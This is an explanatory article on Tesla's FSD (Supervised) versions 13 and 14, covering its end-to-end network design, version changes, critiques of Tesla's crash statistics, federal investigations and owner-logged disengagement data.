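# Tesla FSD versions 13 and 14 and the push toward unsupervised driving

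## What FSD (Supervised) is and what versions 13 and 14 changed

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is driver-assistance software that Tesla offers for its electric cars. It steers, brakes, accelerates and follows a navigation route on most roads while a person in the driver's seat watches and stays responsible. Tesla opened a test version to a small group of owners in October 2020, and since February 2026 it has offered the software by subscription only. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president for AI, said in a June 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, that 1.3 million cars receive it. His talks are a main public source on how the software works.

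Tesla called the software FSD Beta until spring 2024, when it replaced "Beta" with "Supervised". That September it also renamed the package on its price list from Full Self-Driving Capability to Full Self-Driving (Supervised). A Dutch approval opened the European market in 2026, and Tesla has used the name Tesla Assisted Driving there since that autumn.

### Level 2 and the driver's part

The software has been a Level 2 system under all of these names. The levels come from J3016, a standard published by the engineering body SAE International, and run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, while the driver is responsible for the rest of driving, which is noticing and responding to what happens on the road.

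Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence file the company gave European regulators when it requested exemptions from their driver-assistance rules, describes the duties of the driver and the system. The driver decides when to switch the system on and off, supervises it, and immediately takes over all of the driving when necessary. The system must give up control as soon as the driver asks.

A car's automation level depends on what its manufacturer intends, not on how skillfully the car drives. A car that crosses a city without its driver touching the controls is still at Level 2 if its maker expects the driver to supervise. Better driving alone will therefore never move FSD to a higher level. Tesla would have to take over the supervision and the responsibility that comes with it.

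Tesla relies on this division between car and driver when it argues that the system is safe. In the European file, it listed the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for the system's low collision rates, and it called an evaluation of the car's maneuvers alone "a fundamental mischaracterization". That is reasonable for a supervised product, but it also means that crash figures from supervised driving describe the car and driver together and can't simply be applied to the car alone.

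Because FSD (Supervised) depends on the driver's attention, the car monitors it with a cabin camera that watches the driver's face and a sensor that detects force on the steering wheel. Warnings escalate if the driver seems inattentive. After prolonged inattention, the car displays "Take Over Immediately", and if the driver still does not respond, it slows to a controlled stop.

How well this keeps drivers attentive is harder to establish. Tesla examined 513 million lane changes that FSD made in North America and found that a driver-monitoring warning came in the seven seconds before 2.5 percent of them, and a request to look at the road before 0.6 percent. The company takes this as a sign of high attentiveness, but the figures include only the lapses that the monitor caught, and leave out drivers who were facing the road but not paying attention. Tesla also asked the European regulators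 to let the system begin a maneuver even while it is warning the driver.

### From camera images to steering

FSD drives using eight cameras that cover the full circle around the car. Satellite positioning and motion sensors help locate the car, and an onboard computer designed by Tesla processes the data. Unlike most developers of driverless cars, Tesla uses neither radar nor lidar (distance measurement by laser).

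*A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), a keynote for a workshop at the International Conference on Computer Vision, describes FSD as a single large neural network that takes in camera video and other sensor data and outputs the next driving action. This design is called "end-to-end". The traditional approach uses separate modules to detect objects, predict where they will go, and plan a path around them.

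In his June 2026 talk, Elluswamy gave a rough illustration of the scale, not the exact configuration. Seven or eight five-megapixel cameras, running at a high frame rate with thirty seconds of history, produce about two billion tokens, the units into which a network divides its input. The network must reduce these to roughly two, the next steering value and the next acceleration. In a February 2026 talk with the same title, he said the network also takes in navigation instructions, the car's own speed and steering, and sound. The computer issues a new command 36 times a second, or about every 28 milliseconds.

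The network learns mainly from human driving. During training, a computer compares the network's output with what a person did in the same situation and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. These adjustments run "all the way from controls to sensor inputs", Elluswamy wrote in a post reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. The layers that process images therefore adapt to what good steering requires, and engineers don't have to decide in advance which objects to label.

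Elluswamy defends the design by pointing to decisions that drivers make easily but that are hard to write as rules. Suppose a large puddle covers the lane, and the oncoming lane is empty and visible for a long way. Most people would steer around the water. A programmer would have to set one penalty for driving through a puddle and another for crossing the center line, adjust both for visibility and traffic, and then add new terms for the next unusual scene. A network trained on enough human examples can learn the preference without these terms. Elluswamy estimates that Tesla's cars produce about 500 years of driving data a day, and software triggers pick out the rare scenes worth keeping.

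Imitation works less well where examples are scarce. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, a survey from the University of Sydney (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), describes the usual remedy as a second phase of training by reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for results such as wider safety margins and fewer interventions. Much of this can happen in simulation. Tesla has built a second network that generates the view from all eight cameras in response to steering and braking. Engineers can use it to replay an old mistake, such as passing too close to a pedestrian, with the car running newer software. They can also alter a recording so that a car that stayed in its lane cuts in front instead.

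The driver sees the planned path on the center screen. Tesla told the European regulators that this path results from a continuous probabilistic optimization, and that the system therefore does not fit rules written for deterministic software. Engineers can make the network output its estimate of nearby objects or a verbal explanation of a choice, which helps them find faults, but outsiders have no list of rules to inspect. Elluswamy called evaluation the hardest part of the work, because a network can closely match recorded human driving and still drive badly once its own actions change the scene.

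### Versions 12 and 13

The end-to-end design reached customers with version 12 in early 2024. Earlier versions used neural networks to recognize objects, but hand-written rules governed much of how the car responded. Tesla replaced those rules for city streets with one network trained on millions of video clips, and says this removed over 300,000 lines of C++ code.

Version 13 followed in late 2024, only for cars with HW4, the computer and cameras that Tesla has fitted since 2023. Owners of these cars had previously gained little from the newer equipment because Tesla shrank the camera images to suit software written for HW3, the 2019 generation, whose cameras deliver about 1.2 megapixels each. Version 13 used the HW4 images at full resolution, with networks designed for the HW4 chip. Nebot and Berrio Perez put its sampling rate at about 36 frames a second.

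Tesla also claimed to have halved the delay between light reaching a camera and the resulting control command. It did not give the delay in milliseconds, so the practical gain is hard to judge, but at 60 miles an hour a car travels almost three meters in a tenth of a second. Owners noticed sooner that they could now start FSD with the car in park and that the software could reverse, so a trip could begin with the car backing out of the driveway.

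Tesla credits version 13 with shifting FSD use from highways to smaller roads. Highways made up 68 percent of FSD miles on HW4 cars in North America in 2024 and 63 percent in 2025. The quarterly figures support Tesla's explanation only in part, because the shift began before most owners could have had much time with version 13. The highway share fell from 73 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 66 percent in the last, and was 62 percent a year later.

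### Version 14

Tesla released the next major version, v14, in October 2025. Electrek's *Tesla releases FSD v14, first major update in a year* reported that Tesla attributed the wait to its engineers being busy with Robotaxi, the ride-hailing service it had opened in Austin that June. Several of v14's new features clearly come from Robotaxi.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that version 14 increased the network's parameters, the values set by training, tenfold. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) V14.1 with Robotaxi-style dropoffs is here* repeated the figure, but it does not appear in Tesla's release notes, and Elluswamy gave no parameter count in his conference talk later that month. Nebot and Berrio Perez report a roughly thirtyfold increase over version 12. Both figures could be right because they compare version 14 with different earlier versions, but nobody outside Tesla can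 check either one.

Tesla has also withheld the layout of the network and the amount of data behind each version. Nebot and Berrio Perez mention reports, unconfirmed by Tesla, that version 14 contains several specialized sub-networks and a mechanism that selects among them. Elluswamy said that the model can reason at length before it acts when a scene requires it, but he did not say how often it does so in customers' cars.

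The functional changes are better documented. Tesla moved navigation and routing into the vision network, so the car can change its route immediately when a barrier or detour sign appears in front of its cameras. The software still does not plan well far ahead, and in March 2026 Nebot and Berrio Perez listed late lane selection before turns among its weaknesses. The car can also now pull over or yield for emergency vehicles, which it can detect by sound as well as sight.

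"Arrival options" let the driver choose whether a trip ends in a parking lot, on the street, in a driveway, in a garage or at the curb. The car stores the choice for each destination and suggests a default for new ones. Before this, the driver often had to drive the last few meters manually.

Tesla changed how drivers control the car's speed. A new profile called Sloth drives more slowly and changes lanes more cautiously than Chill, previously the gentlest. An update later in October added Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than Hurry. The software now chooses its speed based on the profile, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic, and Tesla has removed the old maximum-speed setting. The reviewer in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving’s biggest improvements from v13 to v14* welcomed the removal as more intuitive. It may be, but drivers remain responsible for their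 speed, and they now influence it by choosing a profile instead of a maximum speed.

Musk also promised fewer reminders to pay attention. Nebot and Berrio Perez confirm a marked drop in these prompts and interpret it as a sign of the model's greater confidence. That interpretation is doubtful because Tesla decides how strict the monitoring is and can relax it even if the driving hasn't improved. The release notes for version 14 still included the sentence "It does not make your vehicle autonomous."

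Version 14.2 was current when Tesla offered demonstration rides at an AI conference in December 2025. The 14.3 series of 2026 introduced a new compiler, the program that translates a trained network into instructions for a particular chip. A better compiler lets the chip produce the same output sooner. Tesla rewrote its compiler using MLIR, a widely used toolkit for building compilers, and claims a 20 percent faster reaction time as a result. Schock (2026), in *Tesla FSD 14.3.8*, presented the rewrite as the core of an August build, but Yeslak, an accessory seller's blog, had already listed it under build 14.3.4 in June. Tesla often repeats its notes from one build to the next, so June is the safer date. In the same notes, Tesla also promises better vision in rare and poorly visible situations.

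### HW3 cars and "v14 Lite"

HW3 cars did not get most of these changes. Electrek reported that about 4 million of them stayed on version 12.6 from early 2025 because the newer networks did not fit their computers. An HW4 board has 16 gigabytes of working memory, twice as much as HW3, and Musk has put its computing power at three to eight times that of the older board. TeslaMagz, a Tesla news site, gives HW3 only about one-eighth of HW4's bandwidth, the rate at which the computer can move data. The chip has to read the network's parameters again for every command, so at the same pace, an eighth of the bandwidth allows for a network very roughly an eighth of the size.

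Tesla worked around this with distillation, training a small network to reproduce the behavior of a large one. The resulting "v14 Lite" went to the first HW3 owners in June 2026. It added parking, reversing, arrival options, and speed profiles for city streets. In his announcement, Elluswamy also promised "significantly improved safety" but gave no figure. Notebookcheck noted that v14 Lite was still more limited than the HW4 software of the time and could not run unsupervised.

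The oldest eligible cars, Model S and Model X vehicles with Intel processors, received v14 Lite only in October, and without the parking functions, reversing or the start from park (Schock, 2026, *FSD v14 Lite erreicht erstmals das alte Tesla Model S/X*). Some HW3 owners' driving computers overheated or failed after the update, according to the OECD's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite Update Causes Overheating and Hardware Failures* (2026). That source is an AI-generated summary for an incident database, and it gives no figure beyond "many owners". It is good evidence that people complained, but it gives little indication of how common the fault was.

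As of early December 2026, the 14.3 series is still the standard software for HW4 cars in North America. Build 14.3.13 began reaching them in late October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes* (2026). Nedelea reported in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that version 15 went to early-access users in November. Schock (2026), in *FSD 15 ist da*, expected a wide release by the end of the year, with a driver still required. TechWeb's *特斯拉FSD V14在国内开始推送 支持车型公布* (2026) reported that Tesla began distributing version 14 in mainland China only on December 4.

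## Crash evidence: Tesla's fleet statistics and federal investigations

Tesla cites crash statistics as evidence that FSD already drives more safely than people do. In July 2025 its chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that a car using FSD was ten times safer. Its board chair, Robyn Denholm, repeated the claim at a shareholder meeting that November. Tesla changed its method the same month and now claims seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. It counts a collision as major if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys.

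### The US average

According to its FSD safety page, Tesla calculates the average distance between crashes by dividing the miles that all US vehicles travel in a year by the number of vehicles in crashes. The mileage comes from the Federal Highway Administration. The crash count comes from the Crash Investigation Sampling System, a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed.

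Neither source divides roads into highways and non-highways as Tesla does, so Tesla splits the national rate in the proportions it finds among its own manually driven cars. It also estimates the national rate of minor collisions by applying the ratio of minor to major collisions among Tesla drivers. The claim of seven times fewer minor collisions is therefore not an independent finding, because nobody counted minor collisions among other American drivers.

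In May 2026 Reuters examined these statistics and had 11 traffic-safety researchers review Tesla's method. Ten of them called the results misleading marketing. The largest error was that Tesla counted its own crashes only when a restraint deployed, while the national figure includes many milder crashes in which a vehicle was towed but no airbag deployed. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former government statistician, redid the ten-times comparison using only airbag crashes on both sides, which the federal data allow, and the advantage fell to about three times. He did not conclude that FSD was three times safer, because the comparison still had other problems.

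One of those is the age of the cars. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8, and most manufacturers added automatic emergency braking and similar features in the years between. "Any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car," Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineering professor who specializes in autonomous-vehicle safety, told Reuters. Tesla's own figures for people driving without FSD give an idea of how much this matters. In the first ten months of 2025, drivers of older Teslas without active safety features had 1.18 major collisions per million miles, while drivers of Teslas with those features had 0.51.

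Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if the software was on at some point in the five seconds before impact. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses a 30-second window in its crash-reporting requirement for manufacturers. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a November 2025 critique, Carnegie Mellon professor Koopman pointed out that drivers facing an unexpected danger can take much longer than five seconds to react. If FSD steers into danger and the driver takes control eight seconds before the crash, Tesla counts the crash under manual driving.

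Tesla's count may miss some crashes. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes after which Tesla said it had received no data because the impact had destroyed the car's equipment. Tesla publishes no fatality rate for FSD because, it says, airbag sensors cannot detect whether anyone died. Koopman finds this a weak excuse, since Tesla must report deaths to NHTSA anyway and has injury records from its own insurance business.

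Drivers also choose when to use FSD, and they tend to switch such systems off in complicated traffic. By some accounts the software also disengages in strong sun glare, so the human driver is left with the difficult miles and the crashes that happen on them. But NHTSA estimates that 60 percent of property-damage-only crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police, which could make the national crash rate look lower than it is and Tesla's look worse by comparison.

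Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, makes a closer comparison than Tesla does. It compares its cars with human-driven ones in the same cities, adjusts for road types and neighborhoods, and publishes with outside researchers in peer-reviewed journals. Tesla uses its national comparison to claim that FSD could save 32,000 lives a year. It assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles.

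Tesla did not answer Reuters' questions. On its safety page, it acknowledges that the national average has limitations and calls comparison within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid" one. That comparison reasonably addresses the objections about vehicle age and airbags, because both groups are Teslas with the same crash sensors. It also reduces the problem of lost data, since a violent crash can destroy the equipment whether FSD or a person was driving.

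### Comparison within Tesla's fleet

The European evidence file contains the most detailed version of this comparison. Tesla used data from January to October 2025 to compare FSD on HW4 cars in North America with people driving Teslas that have active safety features. It then spent several months auditing the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. They checked, among other things, that each crash was listed under the right driving mode and appeared only once.

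The table gives major collisions per million miles. Arterials are main roads for through traffic, urban collectors are the busier streets within a town, and local access roads are the streets people use only to reach an address.

| Road class | Share of miles (FSD / manual) | Major collisions with FSD | FSD rate | Manual rate | FSD rate ÷ manual rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% / 46% | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 (0.46–0.66) |
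| Arterial | 11% / 10% | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 (0.22–0.45) |
| Urban collector | 22% / 33% | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 (0.43–0.59) |
| Local access | 4% / 11% | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 (0.45–0.79) |

FSD has the lower rate on every road class, and none of the four differences is likely to be due to chance. Its minor-collision rate is also lower, at 41 to 52 percent of the manual rate. But the advantage is much smaller than sevenfold. Koopman had calculated a 1.8-fold advantage from the distances on Tesla's safety page, and the highway row gives the same figure.

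Pooling the four rows requires some care, because FSD does more of its driving on highways, where everyone crashes less. The following is a calculation from Tesla's table. FSD had 382 major collisions in 1,912 million miles, a rate of 0.200. Manual drivers had 12,668 in 24,990 million miles, a rate of 0.507. The simple ratio is about 2.5 in favor of FSD. Now suppose that manual drivers had kept their rate on each road class but driven FSD's mix of roads:

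0.631 × 0.213 + 0.105 × 0.459 + 0.221 × 0.760 + 0.043 × 0.999 ≈ 0.394

Dividing 0.394 by 0.200 gives an advantage of about 2.0, so road mix alone accounts for about a fifth of the pooled ratio. Road mix is the only circumstance that can be corrected for with Tesla's data. Tesla says it cannot control for traffic density, weather, road surface, time of day, lighting, or the difficulty of driving situations such as unprotected turns, merges and construction zones. It describes its results as observational associations, not estimates of what FSD causes.

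The five-second window probably can't explain all of the remaining twofold difference. At the manual-driving rate, FSD's miles would have produced about 750 major collisions instead of 382. For the window to explain the whole difference, Tesla would have to have assigned about 350 of FSD's crashes to manual driving, almost as many as it counted for FSD.

Driving conditions are a more plausible explanation. In Europe, people driving Teslas with active safety features had 0.117 major collisions per million highway miles, compared with 0.213 in North America. The European drivers matched FSD's North American rate without using FSD. Roads, traffic and driving habits can therefore produce nearly a twofold difference on the same type of road. It is unknown whether North American drivers choose FSD for miles that are safer by the same margin.

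The two sets of figures also come from somewhat different cars. The FSD figures cover only HW4 cars, which date from 2023 or later. The manual figures cover 25 billion miles in ten months, about as far as Tesla says its whole manually driven US fleet travels in that time, so they must include many older cars. People who pay for FSD may also differ from other Tesla owners in age, income or where they live.

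Elsewhere in the file, Tesla compared lane changes within a better-matched group, HW4 cars whose owners had all turned on the FSD option, between October 6 and November 26, 2025. On highways, it recorded 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes with FSD and 528 in 106 million manual ones, a rate about 100 times lower for FSD. This counts in FSD's favor, because the difference persisted when the cars and owners were more alike. But the gap in overall crashes was only twofold, so the two sets of lane changes probably differed in more than whether FSD was steering.

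### The driver's share of the result

Because these figures cover car and driver together, they leave out crashes that the driver prevented, and Tesla has no count of those. Nine former Tesla data labelers, who annotated driving video to train the software, described such near misses to Reuters. Two said they had seen clips of drivers taking over at the last second because FSD had not recognized pedestrians in a crosswalk. Two others recalled cars on FSD nearly hitting children. Reuters did not see the footage, and labelers see only the clips that Tesla assigns them, so their accounts don't show how often this happens. But they describe the kind of event that would become a crash in a car without a driver. The collision data don't show how often drivers have to step in.

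The figures end in October 2025, the month version 14 appeared, so they mainly cover version 13 rather than the current software. Comparing them with the same months of 2024, when most cars had version 12, gives a rough idea of the effect of upgrading to version 13. The rate of major collisions on urban collectors fell by 43 percent, from 0.672 to 0.383 per million miles, the only statistically significant change. The rates on arterials and local access roads fell by about as much, but those comparisons were based on only 10 and 14 crashes in 2024. The highway rate rose by 17 percent, which could easily be chance.

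Tesla summarizes this as an improvement on every non-highway road class. Minor collisions, which are more numerous, support that reading. They fell significantly on all three classes, by about 40 percent on each. Monthly or quarterly figures are much less reliable. In October 2025, for example, FSD's major-collision rate on local access roads was 1.16, slightly above the manual rate of 1.03, but the FSD rate was based on only 15 crashes.

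### The Dutch approval

On April 10, 2026, RDW made the Netherlands the first European country to authorize FSD (Supervised). The approval followed more than a year and a half of testing and combined the UN rules for driver-assistance systems with an Article 39 exemption, according to EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds*. RDW told Reuters that it bases its decisions on its own road and track tests, not on a manufacturer's marketing or outside statistics. It also noted that the European software differs from the American version.

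RDW declined to say whether it had assessed the validity of Tesla's US numbers. Tesla says RDW helped audit the crash records, but a comparison based on accurate records can still be unfair. After the approval, a Tesla policy manager sent Swedish regulators slides that repeated the seven-times claim from the company's marketing.

Tesla's own European testing is more relevant to that market, but it covers only 793,000 miles. Trained Tesla drivers used FSD in eight countries, and Tesla reports no collisions due to the software. Ordinary European Tesla drivers would have about 0.2 major and 0.6 minor collisions over that distance on a similar mix of roads, so a record of no collisions was quite likely even if FSD was no safer than they are. Tesla also ran more than 230,000 tests of situations such as roundabouts and crosswalks on fixed routes in six cities. It reports a pass rate above 99 percent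 and no safety-critical events. These tests are better evidence of competence in common situations than the mileage is.

### Federal investigations

NHTSA investigates particular failures but has never estimated how FSD's overall crash rate compares with human driving. Its crash-reporting order doesn't require companies to report the mileage needed for that comparison. In a June 2026 letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged the agency to start collecting it (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They also complained that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crash reports as confidential business information.

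In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. Its opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. In six of the crashes, a car on FSD entered an intersection on a red light, sometimes after coming to a complete stop. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault, and Tesla has since taken action there. Other drivers reported that FSD turned into oncoming lanes or crossed double yellow lines.

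NHTSA is mainly concerned with whether such moves happen too suddenly for a driver to stop them. This matters to Tesla's safety argument because a driver who has no time to react cannot prevent a crash. The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation of about 2.9 million cars, which is the first formal stage. In May 2026, Reuters still listed it among four active investigations of FSD and Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler driver-assistance system.

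NHTSA's investigation of FSD in reduced visibility began in October 2024 with four crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. The agency had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, by the time it published *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect that its cameras' view was degraded, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla had developed an update to the detection system, but by its own analysis the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labeling may have led to under-reporting of similar crashes.

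In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars, a step it must take before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026). In July, it sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due on August 12. The agency asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It requested everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of driving by camera alone. It also demanded monthly mileage for each driving mode since July 2024, which would let it calculate crash rates itself.

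Public records of the fatal crashes of 2026 often do not distinguish FSD from Autopilot. On June 19, a Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. NHTSA opened a special investigation, one of nearly 50 since 2016 into Tesla crashes in which driver assistance may have played a part, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). In July, the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency, found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) said this suggested the software was not at fault. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) called the system FSD, while Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* called it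 Autopilot.

In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in NHTSA's redacted filings. They could report only that either Autopilot or FSD had been on. Because neither the system nor its version is identified, these crashes cannot be used as evidence for or against version 14.

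## Disengagement evidence: owners' logs and road tests

Crash statistics leave out the crashes that drivers prevent, and Tesla does not publish how often its customers take over from FSD. The best public substitute is the FSD Community Tracker, a website where owners log their drives. Elias Martinez, one of the testers, built and runs the site.

### How the tracker works

The tracker's contributors are all volunteers. According to Fortune (2025), drivers enter problems on the car's screen during the trip and upload them later, and the top contributors get weekly recognition. Dominik Roth, a blogger who extracted the tracker's data in June 2026, found records for 387 testers. He describes them as mostly experienced, motivated users in North America, so they are not a random sample of people who drive the 1.3 million cars with the software.

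On the tracker, a disengagement means the driver had to steer, brake or accelerate to prevent unsafe or incorrect driving. It is critical if safety was at stake, for example because the car was about to hit something, run a red light or drive on the wrong side of the road. A wrong lane or a discourteous merge is non-critical. A light tap on the accelerator doesn't count as a disengagement. The driver makes these judgments, usually without knowing what the car would have done next, so a nervous driver will log more critical events than a relaxed one on the same road.

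The main figure is miles to critical disengagement, which is the miles owners have logged on a version divided by the critical disengagements they have logged on it.

### Musk's "exponential improvement"

In January 2025 Musk cited the tracker as evidence of exponential improvement. He pointed to highway driving, where version 13 averaged 723 miles between critical disengagements, far more than version 12.

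Electrek's *Elon Musk-approved Tesla Full Self-Driving dataset doubled* explained why this was misleading. Tesla had moved city driving to the end-to-end network a year earlier but left highways on older software. Version 13 merged the two, so the highway figure jumped once as highway driving caught up with years of work on city driving. A single jump between two versions also can't establish an exponential trend.

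The sample was also small, with only about 8,000 miles logged by owners on version 13. Even if every mile had been on a highway, 723 miles per event would mean about 11 events. A month later, with nearly twice the mileage, the average had fallen to 624 miles per event on highways and was 489 on all roads. Fortune (2025) noted that Waymo had last reported 17,311 miles between interventions, based on 2023 data.

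### The figures by version

The table combines figures Electrek published at the time with Roth's from June 2026. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Version | Date of figure | Miles logged | Miles per critical disengagement | Critical disengagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5.1 builds | Autumn 2024 | Over 14,000 | 174 | About 80 |
| 12.5.2 | Autumn 2024 | Over 2,500 | 35 | About 70 |
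| 12.6.4 | June 2026 | Not given | 209 | – |
| 13.2, early builds | February 2025 | About 15,000 | 489 | About 30 |
| 13.2.9 | Mid-2025 | 40,000 | 342 | About 117 |
| 13.2.9 | June 2026 | Not given | 395 | – |
| 14.1, early builds | October 2025 | Over 4,000 | 732 | 5 or 6 |
| 14.2.2.5 | June 2026 | Not given | 1,051 | – |
| All of version 14 | June 2026 | Not given | 1,950 | – |

Performance has clearly improved over the long term, but unevenly. Electrek found that 12.5.2 did five times worse than the builds just before it. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving videos don’t do anything, give us the data* reported that 13.2.9 did worse than the other 13.2 builds, which averaged over 500 miles. Some of these drops may reflect real software faults. Others may come from a few contributors who drive difficult routes or log more strictly, because one person can account for many of the events on a new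 build.

### The apparent collapse after 14.1

Version 14 seemed to improve enormously and then get much worse. In Roth's data, the 14.1 builds averaged 9,263 miles per critical disengagement on all roads and 4,109 in cities. For 14.2, the figures were 1,642 and 696, and for 14.3 they were 1,750 and 853. (Roth's text calls the 9,300-mile peak a city figure, but his code lists it under all roads.)

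When owners have logged few miles, one event can change the average a lot. If they have driven 9,000 miles on a new build and recorded one critical disengagement, the average is 9,000 miles per disengagement. A second event the next day cuts it to 4,500 and a third to 3,000, although the software is the same. Owners had logged 40,000 miles on 13.2.9, so one more event would have moved that average only from 342 to 339. A single event in 9,000 miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one per 1,600 miles to one per 350,000.

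Roth concluded that this happened with 14.1: a few early users had unusually clean drives, and the average fell to a realistic level as more people joined. This is one blogger's analysis, but he published his code, so others can check it. His conclusion is plausible, but several of his arguments for it are flawed.

He cites a very wide confidence interval for 14.1, but the interval in his code is very narrow, from 9,138 to 9,388 miles. Such precision would require about 21,000 critical disengagements and almost 200 million logged miles, far more than the tracker contains, so the interval does not measure the uncertainty in the rate.

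The share of drives with a critical disengagement rose more than fivefold, from 0.2 percent in 14.1 to 1.1 percent in 14.2, which is about as steep as the fall in miles. Roth also argues that the share without one "barely moved", from 99.8 to 98.9 percent, but that share is so close to its ceiling that a large change looks small.

His test for the effect of inexperienced users has the same problem. He compared all testers with those who had logged at least 50 miles, found differences of no more than half a percentage point, and concluded that excluding the less experienced testers changes nothing. But for 14.1, 0.6 percent of all testers' drives had a critical event, compared with 0.2 percent of the experienced group's. Among all testers, the rate therefore less than doubled from 14.1 to 14.2, so much of the apparent collapse in performance depends on which drivers are in the sample.

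An earlier figure also casts doubt on the peak. In October 2025, Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* reported 732 miles per critical disengagement for the first 14.1 builds, which implies at least five events. For the average to reach 9,263 miles with those five included, owners would have had to drive about 46,000 miles on 14.1 without a sixth. The later figure more likely excludes some of the early events.

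Roth then found 17 testers whose results he could compare across versions 13 and 14. Of these, 12 improved or stayed level, and the average share of drives without a critical event rose by 1.6 percentage points. If the versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a result of 12 or more about 7 percent of the time. The comparison includes only people who had a critical disengagement on both versions, so it drops anyone who had none on version 14, which probably hides some of the biggest improvements. It also treats version 14 as a whole, so it can't show whether 14.2 was worse than 14.1.

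The 14.1 peak is best ignored, but the later builds still did much better than version 13. Roth puts the gain at five to eight times, but his own figure of 1,950 miles is only 4.9 times the figure for 13.2.9 and 4.4 times the average for the whole 13.2 series. In cities, 14.3 did 3.9 times as well as 13.2. The monthly share of drives with critical events also fell, from 5.0 percent in September 2025 to 0.8 percent in December. The tracker is noisy, though: that share had jumped to about 11 percent in July and August, when Tesla released no major version.

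The one real dip Roth found was in the share of drives with no disengagement of any kind, which fell from 83 percent in 14.2 to 65 percent in 14.3. Critical events stayed about as rare as before. He traces the drop to build 14.3.2 and blames the new compiler for sudden braking without cause and for navigation errors. In that build, Tesla also changed how drivers report the reason for a disengagement, which may have led owners to log more disengagements. The share recovered in 14.3.3, but according to Tesla Oracle's report on that build's release notes, the car now displays the miles driven since the last intervention, which gives drivers a reason not to intervene.

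### Roth's forecast

Roth also extended the trend and estimated that in about 2031 FSD would reach the level at which Waymo removed its safety drivers. He fitted a line to six points and gave half of the total weight to the most recent, the 1,950-mile average for all of version 14. That average is higher than those for 14.2 and 14.3, presumably because it includes the version 14.1 miles that Roth considers unreliable. Without that point, the same method gives late 2032.

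Two of the points have impossible dates. Roth placed 12.6.4 in mid-2023 and 13.2.9 in mid-2024, each before Tesla had released that major version to customers. Moving both to the first half of 2025 hardly changes the forecast, because older points carry little weight.

The choice of target matters more. Roth assumes, without giving a source, that Waymo needed 30,000 city miles between disengagements. He converts this to 48,000 miles on all roads by dividing by the share of city driving, which would be right only if critical disengagements never happened on highways. Electrek's editor guessed that about 10,000 miles might be enough for a service in a limited area. Elluswamy has set a much higher target, the average distance between human collisions, which Electrek puts at 700,000 miles. On Roth's trend line, FSD would reach 10,000 miles in late 2028 and 700,000 in 2034.

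Elluswamy's bar may be too strict for this measure, since many critical disengagements would not have ended in a collision. Nobody has published the fraction that would have. Roth calculates about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major crash, but he uses crashes that happened under supervision. Those are the crashes drivers failed to prevent, so the ratio doesn't measure how many more crashes there would be without a driver.

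### Tesla's own figures

Tesla evidently tracks interventions, because it has announced improvements in their rate. In September 2024 it claimed that version 12.5.2 had roughly tripled the miles between necessary interventions, and it promised a five- to sixfold gain for version 13 over 12.5. It never gave the starting figure, and it stopped publishing these monthly updates after two months. On the tracker, the gain for version 13 was about 2.7-fold by February 2025.

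The European evidence file cites "disengagement rate improvements" as a sign that FSD is becoming more reliable, and refers readers to its Study 4. But Tesla compares only signs of driver fatigue in that study. Fatigue events were a third as frequent with FSD as in manual highway driving. This result is relevant to supervision, but it does not measure how often drivers took over.

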